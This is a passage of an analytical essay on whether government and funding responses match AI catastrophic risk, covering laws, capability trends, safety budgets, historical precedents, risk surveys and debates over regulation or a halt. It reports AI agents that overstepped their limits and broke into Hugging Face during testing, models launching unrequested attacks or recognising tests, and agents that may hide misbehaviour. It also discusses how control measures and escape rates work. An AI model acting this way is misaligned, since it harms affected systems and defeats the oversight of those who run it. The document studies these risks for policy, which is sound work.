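| Biden's reporting duty | October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 months | A few minutes throughout |
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | A few minutes throughout |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | About 1 hour; end not yet known |
| California's SB 53, counted from SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | A few minutes; about 5 hours |
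| EU duties for general-purpose models | December 2022 | August 2026 | 44 months | Under 4 minutes; at least 16 hours |

While the EU turned a proposal into duties it could enforce, the length of task that models could manage grew more than 200-fold.

That number comes from METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained software problems and tidier than most real work. People can't rely on a model that succeeds half the time. METR also considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated some recent results by up to 20%. A model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous.

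Bengio and colleagues used a stricter standard, which requires AI agents to complete a task reliably. By that measure, the length of programming tasks that agents could manage grew from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year, doubling roughly every seven or eight months. The British institute estimated that frontier capabilities doubled every four months. Over the two years a law might take to write and bring into force, measured capabilities would grow eightfold if they doubled every eight months and 64-fold if they doubled every four.

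The pace could rise further if AI systems do more of the work of developing AI. Mint reported that Anthropic told investors Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic had a reason to impress investors because it had shares to sell, but at least some of the extra output probably made research faster.

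Governments can act much faster when they don't need a legislature. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order took three months to take effect, and the first American chip controls took effect within two weeks of their publication in October 2022. But a later official can remove such measures just as quickly, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order 15 months after it was issued.

Acting early is also risky, because governments may lock in measures that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between this risk and the risk of waiting an "evidence dilemma". Some parts of the existing laws remain useful as AI changes. For example, the EU's Code of Practice requires a new report for each new model, so the duty continues as models improve. The exemptions are the most outdated parts. When the EU left testing out of the Act, a model that could break out of a test was still hypothetical.

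### Money and people

After first-quarter results, the Financial Times put planned 2026 capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, mostly for data centres and chips. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The British and American governments' testing bodies have about $100 million a year between them, an amount the four companies will spend in a little over an hour.

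Charitable money for AI safety is much larger than that, and growing fast. *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a July digest of donors, describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the biggest donor and forecasts that it will more than double its donations this year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. The Swiss foundation Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million, though some of this may go to other causes.

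Nobody seems to have a reliable total. If Longview keeps up its pace and Coefficient gives at least as much, the large donors would provide roughly $800 million in 2026, some of it counted twice. That is about $1 for every $900 of the four companies' capital spending. The OpenAI Foundation could add a lot, since it plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, but its wealth comes from a stake in a frontier developer. The other big donors have been in the field for a long time, according to the bulletin. The publicity since ChatGPT has brought in few new ones.

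Companies may spend more on safety than governments do, but they rarely disclose how much. Anthropic gives no safety budget in its prospectus, but it did disclose that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one sample week in July, according to The Indian Express. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If the 6% share applied to all of that spending, safety received about $350 million in six months, more than three times the yearly budget of the British and American bodies combined. This figure is rough because one week may not be typical and internal use includes work that isn't research.

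Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the 25 scientists who wrote in *Science* before the Seoul summit called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's share was less than a fifth of that. But such a target is hard to police, because safety research can also make models more capable and a company could relabel work it was already doing. Gan notes that outsiders can measure how much computing power a company uses much more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research.

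Staff numbers are just as uncertain. Informal counts in 2025 found around 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. Those counts rely on guesses from team pages and published work, and may miss many company employees. Even if the true number were twice as high, the field would have been smaller than OpenAI, which had about 3,000 employees that year. The field was still many times larger than when *Superintelligence* came out, when a few dozen people worked on the problem.

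The gap in spending suggests that safety is a low priority, but it can't prove that the response is inadequate. Capital spending buys buildings and chips that mostly run ordinary products, while spending on safety research goes largely to people. A regulator usually costs a tiny fraction of what its industry invests, and some of the most useful measures, such as a legal duty to report escapes, would also cost very little. The safety field already struggles to hire good researchers, so it might waste a sudden large increase in funding. It would be better to compare the work that safety needs with the work that people are doing, but nobody has a trusted estimate of how much work is needed.

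### Nuclear weapons, reactors and the ozone layer

Governments have been slow to deal with dangerous technologies before. In June 1945 a group of scientists on the American bomb project, led by James Franck, warned of a nuclear arms race and urged international control. Two months later the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki removed any doubt about the danger. The United States proposed an international authority over nuclear materials in 1946 but could not agree on terms with the Soviet Union. The treaty that banned most nuclear tests came in 1963, 18 years after the warning, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

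AI isn't the first technology to advance faster than the rules governing it. Nuclear weapons did too, and the largest Soviet test, in 1961, was more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Humanity survived, but it came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the fear this caused helped produce the test ban ten months later.

Civil nuclear power offers a closer parallel to the break-ins of 2026. The Soviet government announced the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl only two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. Almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the United States and China had announced an incident channel but had not published a definition of an incident.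 The difference in harm explains much of the gap between these responses. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months and forced more than 100,000 from their homes, while the attack on Hugging Face is not known to have hurt anyone.

The ozone treaty is the more encouraging precedent. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, which alarmed the public. Governments agreed to binding limits on the chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, although researchers had not yet settled the cause of the hole. The limits took effect in 1989.

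California's law on catastrophic risk came 11 years after Bostrom's book and the EU's enforcement powers came 12 years after it, about as long as governments took to agree on the Montreal Protocol. China's rules on generative AI and Biden's reporting duty came sooner, after about nine years, but China's rules mainly control content and Biden's duty lasted only a year. The protocol bound the main producing countries to common limits, whereas AI developers face rules that differ by country, region or state. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. It may one day resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it is not known to have any power to inspect a developer.

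The ozone comparison also makes AI diplomacy look better than it should in one respect, because the chemicals of 1987 were no more dangerous, ton for ton, than those of 1974, so delay did less harm than it does with AI, which keeps improving. But the comparison is also too harsh, because the ozone negotiators had an easier task. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, could hope to sell substitutes. No AI developer has a safe substitute for a more capable model, and its customers want the capability itself.

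Arms control inspectors can look for enriched uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but anyone who steals a finished model can copy it, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Governments built and owned the first nuclear weapons, while private companies own most frontier models and sell them to the public.

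Both precedents were also successes in the sense that they ended in treaties. Governments have known about climate change for as long as the ozone problem, but have done far less about it. In both precedents, the harm that persuaded governments to act also left them able to respond. If Bostrom was right about loss of control, a disaster large enough to produce an AI treaty might be too large for anyone to recover from.

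## Whether the response matches the scale of the risk: the arguments

Someone who thinks AI has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe and someone who thinks the chance is 50% can agree on what institutions have done since 2014 and still disagree about whether it is enough. People also disagree about how strong a response a given risk would justify, how long governments can wait for evidence, and whether they will get a chance to correct their mistakes.

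### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In the best-known survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

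*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" that range from under 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio's estimate is 20% and Dario Amodei's is 10–25%. The list is second-hand, and the people on it were not all estimating the same thing, since "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of control.

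Some recent estimates are higher. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman mentions two in a note to his essay *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

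The result depends heavily on who is asked. People who came to a public event at Harvard on AI risk answered nearly the same question as the researchers in the 2023 survey, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are more likely to be worried already. AI researchers may be biased in the other direction, since few people like to think their own work could kill everyone.

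Surveys also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reports that MIT surveyed 272 experts on 24 categories of AI risk, and that they gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome before 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or harm to civilisation as a whole. Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion, so these answers are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

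Williams's condition raises another difficulty, because most estimates already include a guess about how well institutions will perform. A researcher who says 5% may believe that the danger is small, or that it is large but governments will deal with most of it. In the second case, a government that did less because the estimate was low would make the estimate too low.

These surveys show that many people who understand the technology take the risk seriously, though they can't establish its true probability. An institution that treats the risk as zero therefore needs a reason to think these people are mistaken.

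### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered such a reason in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing new AI methods from developing products that use them and from people adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

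Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals careful, and regulators can step in before a faulty system spreads. If AI reaches every important use this gradually, institutions can learn from small failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to Bostrom's paperclip factory. They argue that an AI system that took orders too literally would fail at simpler jobs long before anyone let it run a factory. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They consider a system that only pretends to behave well an engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help detect the pretense.

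"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observation ruled that out. But AI, unlike an asteroid's path, changes while researchers study it. Developers release more capable models every few months, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

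They favour resilience, which means limiting the damage from whatever goes wrong. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would improve email filters and staff training, because a model doesn't have the information to distinguish a persuasive message meant for a customer from one meant for a victim. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for restricting who can build or obtain powerful models. They argue that it would concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave society exposed if the restrictions failed.

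The most direct objection is that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), writing that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he agreed with them about jobs but not about danger, partly because AI models develop abilities that their makers did not foresee. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that a technology can arrive gradually at first and still turn out unlike any before it.

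### The normal-technology view after the break-ins

The break-ins of summer 2026 tested this view, and both sides cite them as support. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. Many computer security specialists saw the attack only as a company's failure to take basic precautions.

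Narayanan and Kapoor took a position between the two in September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. In their view, the methods will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies organise themselves.

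The incidents partly support their view, because OpenAI had left its usual product monitoring off during the test and ordinary good practice would have helped a lot. The wider economy also looked normal in May, when growth was average and unemployment was below 5%.

But slow adoption did not prevent the attack, because the agents were still in testing and no customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it, and had approved of regulators who concentrated on how people use it. They had also expected bad behaviour to lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI instead let the work continue after several warnings, and shut the models down only after the break-in.

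Their September proposals partly address this problem, since liability and organisational standards would apply to a developer before it sells anything. The proposals also bring the two sides closer on policy, but the sides still disagree about whether AI capability will at some point jump. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture he gave the day before the agents began searching for a way into Hugging Face, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He added that he wasn't losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. If he is wrong about that, institutions will have much less time to learn from small failures than his argument requires.

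### What a given risk would justify

Suppose people did agree on a probability. They would still have to decide how much to spend on reducing it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked through this question (Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*), taking it for granted that somebody will build advanced AI. His basic formula is

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

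where s is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk and δ is the risk of extinction. The effectiveness of the spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. If the risk is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of GDP.

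The formula gives no weight to future generations. Jones also compares the result with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Jones's fuller model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Half of that risk is unavoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The table shows how much he thinks a country should spend each year under these assumptions, and how that amount changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

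| Assumption | Share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |
| Risk of 0.1% | Nothing |
| Spending only a fifth as effective | Nothing |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

These figures seem much too high, because the model in Jones's March 2025 draft appears to compare the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year. If Americans spent a full year's GDP, about $85,000 each, on reducing the baseline risk, the risk would fall by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 to each of them. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, would return only about 40 cents each, so on his own baseline assumptions the right amount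 to spend is nothing.

At the researchers' median estimate of 5%, the same spending would lower the risk by 1.25 percentage points, which is worth $125,000 a person, more than the spending costs. If spending reduces the risk as effectively as Jones assumes, the benefit exceeds the cost once the risk is above about 2.4%. His conclusion that enormous sums could be justified therefore holds, but only for people who think the risk is several times his baseline.

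Nobody knows whether money would work that well. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, or more than $260 million for every person in the informal 2025 count of AI safety staff, and research could not absorb that much quickly. But the sacrifice could take other forms. In the pandemic, people mostly gave up economic activity, and a developer that delays a profitable model similarly gives up income for safety.

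More modest spending is far easier to justify. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it cut the risk of extinction by three in a million. The British and American testing bodies together spend about $100 million a year, a hundredth of the cost of that programme.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion without a model of AI in particular. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Some philosophers argue instead that governments should prevent extinction for the sake of all the people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which a democratic government cannot impose.

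In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praised Jones's analysis as bold and transparent but stressed that its parameters are hugely uncertain. He thought a lack of data was no reason to abandon the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the whole method because they consider the probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy", a phrase from the title of their 2024 essay (listed in *At a glance*). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but they argue that AI catastrophe has no past record or reliable model to work from. They add that the size and direction of a policy's effects are also uncertain, and that a restriction meant to reduce the risk could increase it.

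That is a good argument against using Jones's model to justify a ban. It is a weaker argument against a larger research budget, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support and which is unlikely to do much harm. A finance minister who refuses to use probabilities still has to decide how much to spend, and today's budgets make sense only if the risk is extremely small or extra money would achieve almost nothing.

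### Whether rules should wait for evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI can change faster than researchers can establish what it does. Early rules may turn out to be useless or harmful, but if a government waits for better evidence, AI may cause harm first or spread too far for anyone to control.

American policy on encryption shows how early rules can go wrong. In the 1990s the federal government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted built-in access to private messages, because it feared criminals would communicate in secret. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the rules had lasted, they would have made everybody less secure.

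Social media shows the risk of waiting for proof before regulating. Critics blame recommendation algorithms for many social problems, but it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular algorithm, and researchers still disagree about the effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators were slow to act. A government that insisted on proof might never have acted, and billions of people were already using the products by the time researchers could study the effects.

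Governments can reduce the dilemma by writing rules in advance that take effect only when specific evidence appears. Bengio and other scientists proposed this in 2024, and safety frameworks use the same idea. But the evidence may be ambiguous when it comes, as Anthropic found when it tested its models' knowledge of biology.

Governments can also prepare without restricting anyone. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from LawAI, accepts that nobody knows what the most powerful future systems will be able to do. It argues that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee these systems, so they must start before the systems exist. Hiring engineers and setting up a secure way to receive incident reports would be useful under almost any forecast, and if the danger turned out to be small, the government would have wasted some money.

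Some mistaken policies do much more harm than others. A needless ban could keep a valuable medicine from patients for years, whereas a needless incident report takes up some staff time. The need to wait for evidence is therefore a reasonable argument against a ban but a poor one against incident reporting, especially since the reports would supply some of the missing evidence.

The American response fell short even by the standards of Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the fear of superintelligence is misplaced. They list incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early-warning systems among the measures that would help however AI develops. In their May 2026 essay, they call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" and note that the US government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the debate support.

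### The case that fear has already produced too much regulation

Other critics think governments have done too much. *Freedom First*, an article from the American libertarian group The Advocates, argues that existing law already deals with the harms AI can cause. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, and civil rights law bans discrimination by software as well as by people. It also argues that AI systems generate speech, so requiring companies to get approval for a model's outputs could violate the First Amendment.

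Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related objection about the legitimacy of the rules, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say this was why many scholars opposed California's SB 1047. Someone who thinks superintelligence is an incoherent idea would have seen no good reason for the bill's restrictions. They also note that state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024.

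Some people suspect that fear of AI serves the industry. Lawfare describes how a company can use even a break-in to promote its product, because a warning that its model is dangerously capable also advertises the model. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* observes that a slowdown would partly preserve the leading companies' advantage just as they prepared to sell shares. The article also warns against dismissing the safety concerns for that reason, since AI agents often behave in ways that their makers neither predicted nor wanted.

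The claim about existing law is strongest when a person misuses AI and much weaker when an AI agent acts without instructions, as in the Hugging Face attack, because many computer crimes require intent. Existing law also mostly applies after the harm has occurred, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

The number of bills is a poor measure of how much regulation exists, because most bills never become law. No state law on frontier models requires a company to get approval for its model's output. The rules on everyday uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, affect many more businesses, and the complaint is stronger against them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a category like insurance or hiring can cover both life-changing decisions and a program that merely reads scanned forms. But this is a reason to define those categories more carefully, and it has little to do with catastrophic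 risk.

A lack of ordinary law can also lead to the arbitrary intervention that libertarians fear, as when export controls briefly blocked new Anthropic models in June 2026. A month earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that policymakers who neglected resilience would end up taking extraordinary measures that were more burdensome and less effective.

The demand for more government action also crosses party lines. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy under Trump, and a co-author who did the same under a Democratic president wrote in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (2026) that the country lacked a strong plan. The Washington Examiner's conservative essay *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026) points out that conservatives have long passed laws where markets fail to protect families or national security.

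### Whether improvement is enough

In an interview published in August 2026, the Swiss news site Watson asked Bostrom whether societies and politicians were sufficiently prepared. He replied that it depended on what one expected, but that in some ways developments were better than people might have feared (*L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*). AI systems close to human level already existed, he said, and they spoke naturally and understood human concepts. He added that because these systems had improved year by year, people found it easier to take superintelligence seriously, whereas a sudden scientific breakthrough would have left much less time to prepare.

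He also thought the political setting, though not especially peaceful, was better for developing superintelligence than it had been during either world war or the Cold War.

In the same interview, he said the leading laboratories were working on alignment, but the problem was far from solved and the risk remained considerable. He thought regulation would have to keep changing, and it was high time to consider stronger physical and institutional barriers in case dangerous knowledge became available to everyone.

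These statements are compatible because the interviewer asked about preparation, while most of Bostrom's good news was about the technology. Institutions deserve little credit for AI's gradual improvement, since companies did not make it gradual to give governments time. They do deserve credit for what they did with that time, such as setting up testing institutes that did not exist in 2014.

The best argument for calling an improving response adequate is that nobody should expect a finished solution yet. Cars and aircraft became safer over decades, as engineers and regulators learned from accidents. If safeguards are improving and no disaster has happened, the process may be working.

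Whether the response matches the scale of the risk depends on whether safeguards are improving faster than the danger grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's controls stop 90% of its agents' attempts to escape a test, and 99% a year later. The controls now miss one attempt in 100 instead of one in ten, which is a tenfold improvement. But if the developer also runs many more agents, and attempts rise from 100 to 10,000, successful escapes rise from 10 to 100. If a single escape could be irreversible, the number of escapes matters more than the percentage stopped.

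Nobody publishes figures like these for the whole industry, and the available evidence is mixed. OpenAI monitors its agents more closely than it did in May 2026, but one of its newer models was more likely than an older one to launch an unrequested attack in the British institute's simulation. Bostrom's optimism is therefore reasonable as a comparison with 2014, but it doesn't show that control is keeping up.

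### Whether institutions can catch up after a warning

Governments have often acted only after something went wrong, and sometimes that has been enough. If AI incidents serve as clear warnings and people survive them, governments may not need to have everything ready beforehand. Politicians noticed the Hugging Face attack. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 79*, members of Congress demanded urgent action. Semafor reports that Trump raised the possibility of further controls on AI development. Ted Lieu called his AI Kill Switch Act "urgent, common sense legislation" (Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*).

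By early December, Congress had not passed Lieu's bill, and Trump had chosen a voluntary accord. This shows that a warning helps much less when officials have no powers ready to use. OpenAI could pause its training within days because it already controlled the computers. The delay doesn't prove that Congress ignored the warning, since Congress often takes more than five months to pass a law.

The Center for a New American Security had described the problem in a November 2025 report, eight months before the attack. It found that knowledge of advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". It wanted the government to get better at seeing what was happening, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. Officials can't easily develop these abilities during an emergency. An agency that had never inspected a developer's records would have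 to learn how while the agents were still loose.

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, proposes an inexpensive way to practise. The US government would bring together technical leaders from the AI companies and senior security officials every week to examine incidents and near misses. For each one, they would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what they should do if it were true. Such a council might have taken OpenAI's early signals more seriously than OpenAI did, but only if the company had reported them.

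Bengio and other scientists, writing in *Science* in 2024, wanted much more in place before a warning came. They argued that governments need expert institutions with the authority to act quickly, because legislatures are too slow to respond to each new capability. The table compares some of their demands with the situation in early December 2026.

| Demand in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
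| Compulsory risk assessments | EU law requires them for the most capable models; US federal law does not |
| Developers have to show that their systems are safe | Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Outside auditors have access from the start of a model's development | Illinois will require audits from 2028, but only of compliance |
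| Rules tighten automatically when AI reaches a given capability | Mostly in companies' own frameworks, which they can rewrite |
| Governments are ready to license exceptionally capable systems and halt their development | The leading bills in Congress have not passed |

Europe has gone furthest towards meeting these demands, though most of the developers are in the United States. A critic could answer that the scientists asked for too much, and that a licensing system set up in 2024 might have relied on tests that were out of date by 2026. That is a fair objection to licences, but expert staff and a right of access would have been useful in July 2026 whichever tests were in use.

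Being ready to respond to a warning helps only if one comes. AI agents that have learned to hide might give no sign before they do serious harm, and people may fail to act on the signs they do see, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

### The case that only a halt would be enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that even the full list of demands from 2024 would fail. It argues that developers can't be sure what goals a model has acquired, because they train it on data and reward good results instead of writing out its goals. It adds that nobody knows how capable a system with the wrong goals would have to be before it could stop people from correcting it. In its view, an auditor would have no reliable test for such a system's goals, and a regulator who waited for the system to misbehave would be too late.

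If all of this is right, safety depends on no one building the system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the institute's researchers, therefore calls for coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. By this standard, everything institutions have done since 2014 is inadequate, and increasing testing institutes' budgets tenfold would not change that.

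Each step of the argument is open to doubt. Developers may learn to inspect a model's goals well before models become uncontrollable, and several companies are working on this. Capability may also grow slowly enough for weaker systems to reveal the important faults. But a critic needs to be fairly confident of one of these replies, because Bostrom worried that people might not get a second attempt. Even a one in ten chance that the institute is right would mean a 10% risk of extinction, which is much higher than any government accepts from another technology.

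In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier agrees that any regulation would have to be global but objects that this looks impossible in today's world. He would instead give defenders the best AI available, and he warns that if American models refuse to help them, they will turn to Chinese ones, as Hugging Face had just done.

Better defences would help against criminals and against agents like OpenAI's, which exploited ordinary security flaws. They would be less useful against a superintelligence, and the defenders would have to trust a powerful model of their own. Schneier may well be right that a global halt is out of reach, but that would not make weaker measures sufficient, and people would still be living with a risk they have no good way to remove.

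Narayanan and Kapoor argue that attempting a halt could make things worse. Other developers match leading capabilities within months, so governments would need ever stricter controls, including on research. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train powerful models, a society that had relied on the ban would have few other defences. The institute can reply that other defences would be of little use if the model were uncontrollable.

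A government can act before settling this dispute. Much of what it would need to enforce a halt, such as prompt reports of escapes and a right to inspect large computing clusters, would also help it run an ordinary safety regulator or carry out the resilience policy that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.
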